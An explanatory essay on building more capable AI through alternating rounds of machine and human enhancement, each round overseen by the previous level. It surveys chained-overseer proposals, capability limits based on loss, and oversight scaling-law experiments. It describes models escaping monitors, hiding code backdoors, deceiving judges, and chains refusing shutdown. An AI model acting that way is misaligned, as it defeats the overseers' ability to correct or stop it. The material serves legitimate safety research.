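# Raising human and machine intelligence in alternating rounds, with each level overseen by the one before

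## What the proposal says and where it came from

One proposed way to reach very capable AI is to raise human and machine intelligence in alternating rounds. Developers would build a machine somewhat more capable than any that exists, test it, and use it to make some people more capable too. Those people would then build the next machine. Many others would deliberately stay at their existing level and watch the more capable people and machines. The hope is that nobody ever has to judge a mind far more capable than their own.

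One full cycle is a *round*. It runs roughly like this:

1. People decide how much more able the next machine may be, then build and train it.
2. They test it before relying on it.
3. They use it to raise the ability of some people. This *human enhancement* covers anything that increases what people can understand and do, from an AI assistant to changes in the brain.
4. Most people hold back from the enhancement. They become the *previous-level overseers*, who watch both the new machine and the people it has helped to raise.
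5. They decide whether to begin another round.

| Round | Who builds | Who is raised | Who stays behind to oversee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People at level 0, meaning today's people with today's tools, build machine 1 | Some of them reach level 1 with machine 1's help | The rest of level 0 watch machine 1 and the people at level 1 |
| 2 | People at level 1, working with machine 1, build machine 2 | Some of them reach level 2 with machine 2's help | The rest of level 1 watch machine 2 and the people at level 2, while level 0 goes on watching level 1 |
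| 3 | People at level 2, working with machine 2, build machine 3 | Some of them reach level 3 with machine 3's help | The rest of level 2 watch machine 3 and the people at level 3, while the lower levels keep their posts |

A *level* is the ability of the humans and machines at the end of a given round. The *gap* is the difference in ability between an overseer and the system or person overseen, and the arrangement is meant to keep it small. A forum post, *Daisy chaining epsilon step verifiers*, describes a machine-only version in simple notation. Human intelligence is H, and each system in a series exceeds the one before by a small amount e, so system n has intelligence H + n × e. Each system checks only the next one, and humans check only the first. An ordinary person overseeing system n directly would face a gap of n × e, which grows with every step, while the system just below it faces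 a gap of only e, however long the series becomes. Ability is not really one number, since a machine can be far ahead of people in mathematics and behind them in something else, but the arithmetic shows how a chain of overseers could keep the gap small.

### Why a large gap is a problem

An AI system has *alignment* if it pursues what its developers or users intend. *Oversight* means checking whether it does, by testing the system and examining its output, and correcting or stopping it when something is wrong. The two depend on each other because developers use people's judgments of a model's answers to train it. This works as long as those people can tell a good answer from a bad one. A reviewer who cannot follow a program or a proof can only judge how convincing it looks, and so will give a wrong answer the same rating as a right one if both look equally convincing.

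The problem gets worse if the machines do the designing. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good published the argument that most later writers start from, and *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023) reprints its central passage. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The alternating procedure is meant to remove the need for that condition, or at least to rely on it less.

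Good's process can happen without a single program that rewrites itself. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines recursive improvement as AI helping with the research and development that leads to better AI, which can then help even more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that the work may be divided among AI agents, humans, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure, as long as the improvements from one cycle increase the capacity for further improvement. On that reading, raising human and machine intelligence in turn is a kind of recursive improvement in which people are among the parts that improve.

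### Improving the means of improvement

The idea of putting people inside such a loop is slightly older than Good's paper. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, wrote *Augmenting Human Intellect: A Conceptual Framework* at the Stanford Research Institute. Engelbart (1962) treated a person and their aids to thinking as one system. He thought that a person's native intelligence was unlikely to be what limited their intellectual effectiveness. Dozens of disciplines could contribute better aids, and he expected any one improvement to set off a chain of others. He saw no end to this until all those disciplines stalled.

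Engelbart later turned this into a rule for organisations. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *An ABC Model for Bootstrapping Collective IQ* calls an organisation's main work, such as writing legislation or building mousetraps, its A activity. B activity improves A, and C activity improves B, so the organisation gets better at improving itself. Engelbart called this strategy bootstrapping, and wanted the people who made its products to use them in their own work. He also insisted on developing what he called the Tool System alongside the Human System, which included skills, knowledge and procedures, so new machines alone would be only part of the improvement.

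That is recognisably the mechanism behind the alternating procedure, but it understandably lacks oversight of the machine. Looking back on the framework, Engelbart wrote that he viewed the computer "merely as a supportive tool", and such a tool has no aims that could diverge from its user's. Oversight hardly becomes a question until the machine can do the research on its own.

### A chain of overseers

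Stuart Armstrong, later known for research on AI safety, took up that question in a paper called *Chaining God*, usually dated to 2007. When announcing the paper to a mailing list, Armstrong (2008) granted that the idea of limited humans guiding a supremely intelligent AI sounded ridiculous, but argued that it could be done. A chain of gradually lesser intelligences would connect the top machine to people. At each step, the AI and the chain would check whether the AI was still trustworthy. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said this approach replaces the hard problem of making a machine friendly with the somewhat easier problem of deciding whether to trust one.

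Armstrong thought people were hopeless at predicting where a moral system would lead but good at saying whether they would accept the result. His scheme therefore has the machine work out the consequences and people judge them. He called the procedure political, because the outcome depends on what people decide along the way and how they decide it. He also called it imperfect, because it aims for a suitably great, non-lethal future rather than the single best one.

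The chain stays connected because not all of its members move up. In an earlier wording of *AGI Chaining*, LessWrong's wiki entry on the proposal, a mildly superhuman machine would build its successor and then remain at its own level so that people could still communicate with it. The same would happen at each later level. This is the clearest precursor of the previous-level overseers, except that Armstrong's overseers above the human level are machines.

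Armstrong was frank about how the chain could fail. The later version of the entry, the Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, gives his list:

- If a machine at any level declares itself untrustworthy, or another party declares it so, the chain should gather diagnostic information and people should start again from scratch. They should also start again if the chain passes its checks and then behaves badly.
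- If the chain refuses to shut down and can make the refusal stick, people can only negotiate and hope.
- If the chain keeps failing, or reaches a level at which it reports that the checking is holding it back too much, people must either accept that limit or accept a machine they cannot trust.
- If the chain breaks invisibly, humanity is probably doomed.

Armstrong also described drawbacks the chain would have even if it worked. Each machine may improve on its maker only as far as the maker can still understand it. Supervision at every level takes time, and every restart goes back to a machine simple enough for humans to understand. The chain would learn only from present human values, so he doubted that it would produce anywhere near the best possible future. The earlier wording of the entry adds that the chain is also inefficient because the top must wait for consent from the bottom before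 it can act.

The other items depend on the invisible break, because restarting helps only if somebody notices the failure. A reply to *Daisy chaining epsilon step verifiers* argues that a chain works only if verifying is easier than deceiving, which seems doubtful among humans. Without extra resources and the ability to collect evidence, even a cleverer person often cannot tell whether a less clever one is lying. If so, a small gap in intelligence is not enough, and the overseer also needs some advantage that the system lacks, such as time, numbers or access to the system's inner workings.

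Others reject all strategies of this kind. *Godzilla Strategies* borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens and compares using one AI to oversee another to asking Godzilla to stop Mega-Godzilla. *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* makes the same complaint about AI companies, which it describes as planning to use slightly superhuman AI to align superintelligent AI. It argues that the companies have in effect given up on solving alignment and are counting on an untried method. Both objections are strongest when every level above the first is a machine. One possible reply is to put people at each level, but much then depends on whether enhanced people are more trustworthy than equally capable machines.

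### Bringing people up with the machines

Francesco Cortese (2014), in *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion*, made human enhancement a compulsory part of the process. He starts from the premise that superintelligence is dangerous because it is relative. An agent far more intelligent than those around it also has far more capacity to change the world, which he calls control. If everyone's intelligence rose together, nobody would be superintelligent compared with anyone else, only compared with those who came before.

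Cortese contrasted this with the leading proposal of the time, Coherent Extrapolated Volition, in which an AI with a permanently fixed goal works out what humanity would want if people were smarter and more inclined to agree. He doubted that any goal could stay unchanged through repeated self-modification. He also thought the plan was unethical because it lets one agent decide humanity's fate and binds a self-modifying mind to values it did not choose.

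In his alternative, the AI divides its self-improvement into increments. At each increment it must devise an "intelligence-equivalency test", something like the Turing test, to compare itself with humans. It must then find a way, perhaps through neurotechnology, biotechnology or nanotechnology, to raise biological human intelligence until the two are approximately equal by that test. The designers build the AI to treat this as a problem to solve on the way to its next upgrade, so that it cannot improve again until people have caught up.

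Cortese expected people to improve more slowly than AI, for two reasons. A person whose brain changes too quickly may lose the feeling of continuity between their past and future selves, whereas an AI has no evolved fear of death to make it mind such a break. Improving a brain also requires both knowing what to change and having the technology to change it, while changing software is as easy as editing a file once someone knows what to change. To make up for this difference, he proposed gradual mind uploading, which means replacing the parts of a person's brain one at a time with computer simulations. The person would then be software too, and as easy to modify as an AI. He also expected many equal minds to be more likely to find the right answer than one superior mind, because they could reach answers independently and then debate them.

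The paper is an argument, with no experiment and no worked-out test. Cortese's central claim is that his proposal avoids the need for goals that survive self-modification, but the scheme depends on one such goal, because the machine has to keep treating human enhancement as a required step each time it rewrites itself. The AI also writes the test that decides whether humans have caught up, so a misaligned AI could make the test too easy. No one stays at the old level to act as overseer, and Cortese could hardly have wanted anyone to, because a population left there would create the inequality he thought dangerous.

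Eleven years later, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta's AI laboratory FAIR, proposed a version without uploading. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, published that December, they argued that the field should replace the goal of AI that improves itself with *co-improvement*, in which humans and AI do AI research together and each raises the other's ability. They think this would be both faster and safer. Large advances in AI have tended to pair new data with a new method, as when the neural network AlexNet was trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures, and finding each pairing took human researchers much effort and many dead ends. AI that is good at working with researchers should shorten the search for the next one. Co-improvement should be safer because people who take part in every step can steer the research, whereas an autonomous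 system might pursue a badly specified idea of what it means to "solve AI".

The proposal relies on ordinary machine-learning practice. Developers would write benchmarks that measure how well an AI collaborates on research, then create training data and methods that raise the scores, much as they have done for coding. Weston and Foerster list the activities to cover, including choosing problems, designing and running experiments, analysing errors, and jointly developing safety methods and the written principles that guide a model's behaviour. They consider *scalable oversight*, methods for weaker supervisors to judge the work of stronger AI systems, a related solution. Their proposal adds that the AI should help, for example by finding flaws in its own design.

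They say much more about improving the AI than about improving the people. Nearly every entry in their list describes a research task to share. The entry for mutual improvement aims for greater intelligence in both humans and AI but gives no method for increasing it in humans. Like Cortese, they report no experiment and keep no population at an earlier level. They also don't limit the size of a step or require a test to be passed before the next one. An AI's help in finding its own flaws is most useful when the AI is already aligned, and it's uncertain whether it would be.

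The argument about speed may not last either. It depends on AI not yet being mature enough to improve entirely by itself, but Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more dimensions. They even expect success to lead eventually to a superintelligence that can improve itself. At some point human collaborators would probably slow the work down, and safety would then be the only reason to keep them involved.

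Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expressed much the same worry in *Import AI 437*. He called co-improvement a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. The paper reminded him of a scene in the television series *The Wire* in which a rising crime boss tells a security guard that the guard wants the world to be one way, but it is the other. Clark suggested that researchers who see automated AI research coming may have written up their anxiety as a position paper. Weston and Foerster themselves provide some evidence for his doubt when they observe that the leading laboratories are clearly aiming at self-improving AI.

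### A composite, and only partly built

No single text appears to combine better machines, humans with raised intelligence and a retained population of overseers, but several come close. *Enhancing Human Capabilities through Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence with Shared Sensory Experiences* (2023) describes a cycle in which AI raises human intelligence and the enhanced people build more advanced AI. Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* suggests using AI labour to help make enhanced human labour possible. Paul Christiano's iterated amplification is a method for building the next machine, and OpenAI presents it as a way to train AI on tasks that people cannot directly perform or judge. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on institution design is the closest source for the idea of a large population of less able overseers watching a few abler minds.

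The full procedure therefore combines ideas that partly conflict. Cortese wanted no gaps between people. Keeping some people at the previous level as overseers deliberately creates a gap, with some inequality accepted so that people unchanged by the latest round can oversee it. Anyone who combines the two ideas has to say how much inequality is safe, and for how long.

As of December 2026, the machine half of the loop is well ahead of the human half. AI already does a growing share of AI research, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that the process is self-sustaining only if each cycle's gains also add to the capacity for the next. People who work with AI assistants can do more than they could without them, but that is different from a lasting increase in human intelligence. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds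 It, Everyone Dies*, favours augmenting human intelligence but describes the technology as in its infancy. Carl Shulman (2023), in *Comment on 'We have to upgrade'*, judged that the available enhancements would let people keep up with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level ability, for no more than a few weeks or months. He argued that if they help, it will be because somewhat abler people make better decisions early on, above all in aligning the first such systems.

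## Choosing how far each level may exceed the last

Every round begins with a decision about how much more able the next machine may be than its overseers. A rule such as "slightly more able" means little unless someone can measure the abilities of both. The people setting the rule also need to know how fast oversight gets worse as the gap widens, because otherwise they have no basis for choosing a limit.

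### What a single number leaves out

An obvious candidate for the scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. It combines the results of many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one number. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives Epoch's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year. Developers could agree that the next model may score at most five points above the last, which is between three and four months of progress at that rate.

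But the rule would treat all five-point gains alike. A model might gain five points by improving at mathematics, where a computer can often check the answer, or at persuading people, which makes an overseer's work harder.

AI models' ability is uneven even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 short questions that people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into 136 families of four near-identical variants. In each family, at least three out of four human raters solved the original question, typically in about a minute. The five best of the 18 models tested answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter measure is how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of a family's four variants four times. The same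 five models averaged 85.8% on this measure.

If errors were random, a model that was right 98% of the time would get sixteen in a row right only about 72% of the time. The five models did better than that, so their errors probably cluster in particular questions. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models. The average score of such a model doesn't show where its blind spots are.

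The best models still outscored the human raters on these easy tasks. The raters got 90.8% on a single try, even though Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong. A rule about gaps has to account for skills where a model is unusually strong as well as those where it is unusually weak. A machine whose average is only slightly above its overseers' could be far ahead of them at the skill it would need to mislead them.

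### OpenAI's proposed limit

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed roughly the kind of limit that the alternating procedure needs. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue for restricting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory should have to show that it has enough safeguards before it passes each threshold.

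Under the first principle, raising human ability would help justify permitting a more capable machine. Altman and Brockman would keep a limit even if alignment were solved, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). But they do not give a number for the limit. Constantin points out that they also do not say who would check that laboratories comply.

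They favour *perplexity* as a yardstick, which measures how well a language model predicts text. In pretraining, developers train a model on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. They then show the model text it has not seen and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. The model's *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

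OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, so progress in prediction should be the thing to track, however much of the research is automated. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and that its models began to resolve open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76.

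Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between about 0.70 and 0.68 but admits he does not know what they will be. He proposes that developers commit to stopping at a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning.

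His admission exposes a weakness of the scale, which can rank machines but can't be used to predict what the next step down will bring. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, complained that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point. The scale also lacks a human reference point. Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, but a person's skill at guessing the next fragment of a computer program is little evidence of whether they could oversee a machine.

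Loss has also started to fall faster. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the earlier rate but would take less than five months at the later one. A limit on loss controls the size of a step but not how long it takes, unlike the waiting period between models that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed.

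### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but found three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The main one is that it covers only pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its better attempts. This stage teaches models to solve science problems and write code without changing the pretraining loss.

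oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out some of Kaplan's figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal capability index:

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. If Anthropic's index uses about the same scale as Epoch's, a limit on loss would have missed most of a year's progress. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest index, so loss does not rank the models correctly. Mowshowitz makes the same point using OpenAI's own graph, which shows that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

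Kaplan also points out that laboratories under a limit could shift a model's perplexity by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. They would also have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks might be the more dangerous way to gain capability. Ivanov gives an extreme example of how weakly perplexity can track ability. A model that can never output the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it gives zero probability to something that does occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable.

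Ivanov estimated how much a limit on loss would slow progress, using 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted each model's score on Epoch's index to its loss and release date. At a fixed loss, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best models of this type. That is 52% of the pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%, so by the central estimate a cap would roughly halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could be smaller in practice, because a real cap would also push effort into the later stages of training, which could then advance faster than they did in the data. Ivanov is unsure whether the result carries over to the leading laboratories' closed models.

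Comparing laboratories is also difficult. Davidmanheim observes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic nearer to any fixed limit. Each company also tests on its own data. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. This problem looks fixable, since Ivanov adjusted for how each model splits text and ran all 19 models on the same material. The gap left by reinforcement learning is harder to repair because it comes from what loss measures.

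Kaplan would rather combine several measures, which according to oaoage include overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is closest to what the alternating procedure needs to measure, which is the gap between a machine's skill at getting past its overseers and their skill at catching it.

### Turning a gap into a probability

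Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure that gap directly. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that wants to escape its notice. They scored both with Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings gives the odds. If O is the overseer's rating at a game and S is the rating of the system it oversees, the overseer's chance of winning is

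p = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − O) / 400))

An overseer with an equal rating wins 50% of the time. One that is 200 points behind wins about 24% of the time, one 400 points behind about 9%, and one 400 points ahead about 91%.

Each model had two ratings in each game, one as the overseer and one as the system trying to get past it. The researchers played the models against each other and chose the ratings that best fitted the results. They measured general ability by the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

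The next step was to connect general ability to skill at a particular game. The researchers proposed a line in three pieces. If g is general ability, the rating at the game is

- a constant low value when g is below a threshold g1, because the player cannot really play;
- that low value plus m × (g − g1) when g is between g1 and a second threshold g2, so that each extra point of general ability adds m points of skill;
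- a constant high value when g is above g2, because the player has nothing left to learn.

They first tried this on a counting game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and their ratings followed the predicted shape, levelling off once the models had found the winning strategy. The fit was looser among the weaker models. The researchers suspect that Chatbot Arena ratings reflect what people like in an answer as well as how intelligent the model is.

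The slope m is the number of points of skill gained for each point of general ability. If m is 2, a machine that is 100 points ahead in general ability gains 200 points of skill from that lead, and if m is 0 it gains none. Overseers and the systems they watch have separate slopes, so the same increase in general ability can help one side more than the other.

### The four oversight games

The main experiments used four games, each a simplified version of a problem that an overseer might face.

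In Mafia, the overseers are five villagers who try to identify the player who is secretly their enemy through discussion and voting. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge who cannot see the source material decides between them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a working program, and the overseer has to say whether the program contains one. In Wargames, one model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates events and rules after five simulated months on whether the AI escaped.

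Engels and colleagues then used the fitted lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. The estimates assume the gap is split into the number of steps that works best.

| Game | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | The overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | The overseer (the debaters barely improve) | 51.7% |
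| Backdoor Code | The system | 10.0% |
| Wargames | The overseer (the escaping AI barely improves) | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is by far the highest score, but it is barely better than guessing, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. In the other games, random play almost never wins. Encouragingly, stronger judges were better at finding the truth, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading the judge. The same pattern appeared on two other sets of questions, but the results on a third were mostly flat. Debate also depends on the two debaters really opposing each other, and capable models might cooperate to fool the judge.

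Backdoor Code has the opposite pattern. Overseers start with an advantage, but the systems gain more from extra intelligence than the overseers do. The systems gained because smarter models produced working faults more often. Those faults were no harder to detect than the working faults of weaker models.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to current systems. The researchers ran most of the games between February and April 2025 with 14 models, the strongest of which was a version of GPT-4o. The models' general ratings ranged from 1,103 to 1,377, so the largest gap between them was 274 points, and the estimates for a gap of 400 extend the fitted lines beyond the data. The researchers also instructed the models to deceive. A model that had learned to deceive in training might behave quite differently, and would probably have had more practice. The differences in slope seem more reliable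 than the percentages. They suggest that the same gap in general ratings could be tolerable for one kind of oversight and far too large for another.

### Dividing a large gap into steps

*Nested scalable oversight* is a chain in which each approved system becomes the trusted overseer of the next, stronger one. Engels and colleagues model it by dividing a total general gap D into n equal steps, so that each overseer checks a system D/n points above it. One failure puts an untrustworthy machine in the overseer's place, so every step has to succeed. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product

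P = p1 × p2 × … × pn

where each p comes from the Elo formula. Smaller steps make each p larger but add more of them to multiply, and the best number of steps depends on which effect is stronger.

The case where both slopes equal 1 is simple enough to work by hand. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning how many points better it is at overseeing than an equally intelligent system is at getting past it. Each step then has the same chance of success, and

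P = (1 + 10^((D/n − A) / 400))^(−n)

If the total gap is 400 points and the advantage is 600, the exponent of 10 for a single step is (400 − 600)/400, or −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, so the step succeeds with probability 1/1.316, or 76%. With two steps of 200 points, the exponent is −1, so each step succeeds with probability 1/1.1, or 91%, and both succeed 83% of the time.

Now remove the advantage. A single step succeeds 1 time in 11, which is 9%. Each of two smaller steps succeeds 24% of the time, but both succeed only 6% of the time. Continuing the calculation for more steps gives this:

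| Number of steps | General gap at each step | Success with a 600-point advantage | Success with no advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 76% | 9% |
| 2 | 200 | 83% | 6% |
| 3 | 133 | 82% | 3% |
| 4 | 100 | 80% | 2% |
| 10 | 40 | 68% | 0.03% |

Small steps help only where the task favours the overseer, and even there, making them smaller soon stops helping. Without that advantage, an overseer has at best an even chance against the next system, however small the step, so each added step at least halves the chance that oversight succeeds throughout. For a total gap of 400 points, the overseer's advantage must exceed about 174 points before two steps are safer than one. This threshold quantifies the objection that a chain works only if verifying is easier than deceiving.

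For equal slopes, Engels and colleagues proved that a single step is best when the overseer has no advantage or is at a severe disadvantage. They also proved that when the advantage is very large, the best number of steps approaches D × ln(10)/400, where D is the gap in points. A gap of 1,500 points would then need about nine steps of around 170 points each. Their numerical results include cases where dividing the gap raises the chance of success from about 5% to about 95%.

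Those conditions may not last. If the system gains more from general ability than the overseer does, as in Backdoor Code, the overseer's advantage shrinks with each level. Suppose overseers start 600 points ahead, and each extra point of general ability adds 1 point to their skill and 1.5 to the skill of the systems they watch. The advantage is gone once general ability has risen by 1,200 points. Early rounds would go well and give little warning of trouble in later ones. For Backdoor Code, Engels and colleagues calculated that a single step is best for small and large gaps, and two steps are best for a range in between.

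Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, and they may not be. A machine that passes with a small unnoticed flaw could be a slightly worse overseer for the next one, so errors would build up faster than calculated. Or a method that catches deception at one level might keep catching it at the next for the same reason, making the chain safer than calculated. The researchers tested only single steps, so we can't tell from their data which is more likely.

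### How errors compound over rounds

Even a small risk of failure in each round adds up over many rounds. If oversight succeeds 99% of the time in every round, the chance that it never fails in ten rounds is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%. At 95% per round, the chance falls to about 60%. Engels and colleagues express this decline as a half-life, the number of rounds after which the chance of having kept control falls to one half. The half-life is about 69 rounds at 99% per round and between 13 and 14 at 95%.

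Under the Elo formula, an overseer that succeeds 99% of the time has to be about 800 points better at its task than the system is at evading it. A 99.9% success rate requires about 1,200 points, and each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires roughly another 400. The overseer in the worked example, with its 600-point advantage, would fail about 3% of the time even against a system no more intelligent than itself. No choice of step size could bring its failure rate down to 1%, so to reach that level the developers would have to find a better method of oversight.

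For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite American nuclear safety standards, which require fewer than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation. The failure rates in the games are far higher.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because only unnoticed failures compound this way. When people notice a failure, they can start again, as in Armstrong's chain.

### What raising the humans would change

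Engels and colleagues model a chain of machines in which a more capable overseer takes over at each step, but no overseer improves. The alternating procedure uses people as overseers and raises their ability between rounds. The paper does not cover this case, but its formula extends to it without much difficulty.

Suppose each new machine is 100 points above the last, both slopes equal 1, and the overseers have a 600-point advantage at equal intelligence. Ordinary people oversee the first machine, and people whose intelligence is raised in one round oversee the machine built in the next. The outcome depends on how much of each 100-point step the people make up.

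| Share of each step that people make up | Gap in the tenth round | Chance that all ten rounds succeed |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 points | 58% |
| Half of it | 550 points | 9% |
| None of it | 1,000 points | 0.02% |

If people keep up completely, the gap stays at 100 points and oversight is no harder in the tenth round than in the first. If they make up only half of each step, the shortfall accumulates, and their chance of catching a deceptive machine falls from 95% at the start to 57% by the tenth round. A procedure that raises people too little can therefore look sound for several rounds before it fails.

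A chain of trusted machines with the same steps would also achieve the 58% in the first row, because the formula gives the same result for an enhanced person and a trustworthy machine of equal ability. Any benefit from using people must therefore come from some other difference, such as being easier to trust or having a larger advantage at the task than a machine would. Adding overseers could also help, provided they do not all make the same mistakes.

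If human general ability rises by 100 points, the machine's may rise by 100 points multiplied by the overseer's slope and divided by the machine's slope, which keeps the odds constant. With equal slopes, the machine may rise by the full 100 points. If its slope is twice the overseer's, it may rise by only 50. On a task where general ability barely helps the overseer, making people more intelligent would justify almost no increase in the machine's ability. This complicates OpenAI's principle that limits can loosen as human abilities grow, because the loosening would have to depend on which abilities grew.

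Enhancing people also adds a second check to each round, because the newly enhanced people must be overseen as well as the new machine. If each check succeeds 99% of the time and failures are independent, the chance of getting through ten rounds without a failure drops from 90% with one check per round to 82% with two.

On the other hand, including people could make the chain less brittle. In the machine-only version, one missed failure is fatal because the untrustworthy machine becomes the next overseer. A person's trustworthiness need not depend on whether the last machine was sound, so human overseers in the fourth round might still catch a problem that everyone missed in the third. This may help less if the third machine designed their enhancement or is part of it, because a hidden fault in that machine could then affect the judgment of the people meant to find it.

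All of these calculations use a scale from experiments in which Engels and colleagues used only language models as overseers, so it includes no human scores. To apply the formula to a real round, developers would have to have people play games like these before and after enhancement and measure how many points of oversight skill the enhancement added.

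## Training the next machine under the current level's supervision

Once people have decided how large the next step may be, they have to train a machine that is better than they are while relying on their own judgment of its work. Training needs a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones. In Go, a computer can supply the signal by checking who won. For economic policy or scientific research, the signal has to come from people, who may not be able to follow the machine's work.

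Some researchers try to make the supervisor temporarily more capable by giving it extra time or AI assistants. Others leave the supervisor weak and hope that the student will learn more than its supervisor knows.

### An overseer with more time and an assistant

In December 2014 the AI researcher Paul Christiano described a machine that takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. He called this approval-directed behaviour. Such a machine works best with a very intelligent overseer, but no such overseer exists at the start.

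Christiano's solution was to build the overseer gradually. A person who thinks for a long time can judge an agent slightly smarter than they are. That agent can then help judge one slightly smarter than itself. He expected this to continue until available technology, rather than the overseer's ability, limited how smart the next agent could be.

He named the human Hugh and the machine Arthur. An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if Arthur paused and asked him. Asking every time would take too long, so Arthur asks about only some of its actions, and a model trained on Hugh's answers predicts the rest. Before answering, Hugh may consult another copy of Arthur. The copy helps little at first, but its advice improves as Arthur learns from the ratings, so later ratings come from a more capable pair.

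Arthur improves continuously in this scheme, so people would have to add any pauses or limits on step size. The scheme also relies on one copy of Arthur to advise Hugh honestly about another copy's actions. If Arthur has a flaw that Hugh cannot see, both copies have it, and the adviser may well not mention it.

### Splitting a question among copies

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned this idea into a training method. *Amplification* makes an overseer more capable by giving it time, helpers or copies of an AI assistant. *Distillation* trains one faster model to reproduce what the slower amplified system does. *Iterated amplification* alternates the two:

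1. A person receives a question that is too hard to answer directly and thinks of a smaller question that would help.
2. A copy of the current model answers the smaller question. The person repeats this a fixed number of times.
3. The person combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to go straight from the original question to the final answer.
5. Copies of the improved model become the new helpers, and the person can now manage harder questions.

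Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. Nobody wants to wait ten years to see which works better, and a person's quick judgment may be far from the best one. The person could instead ask copies of the model about each design's usefulness, cost and risks. The question about cost splits into construction, maintenance and disruption, and the one about construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs.

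The person has to make value judgments to combine the answers, such as which risks are acceptable. The model is supposed to learn these judgments along with the skill of answering. The main difference from AlphaZero, a game-playing system with a very similar training loop, is that success here is defined only by how the person splits questions and combines answers, rather than by the rules of a game.

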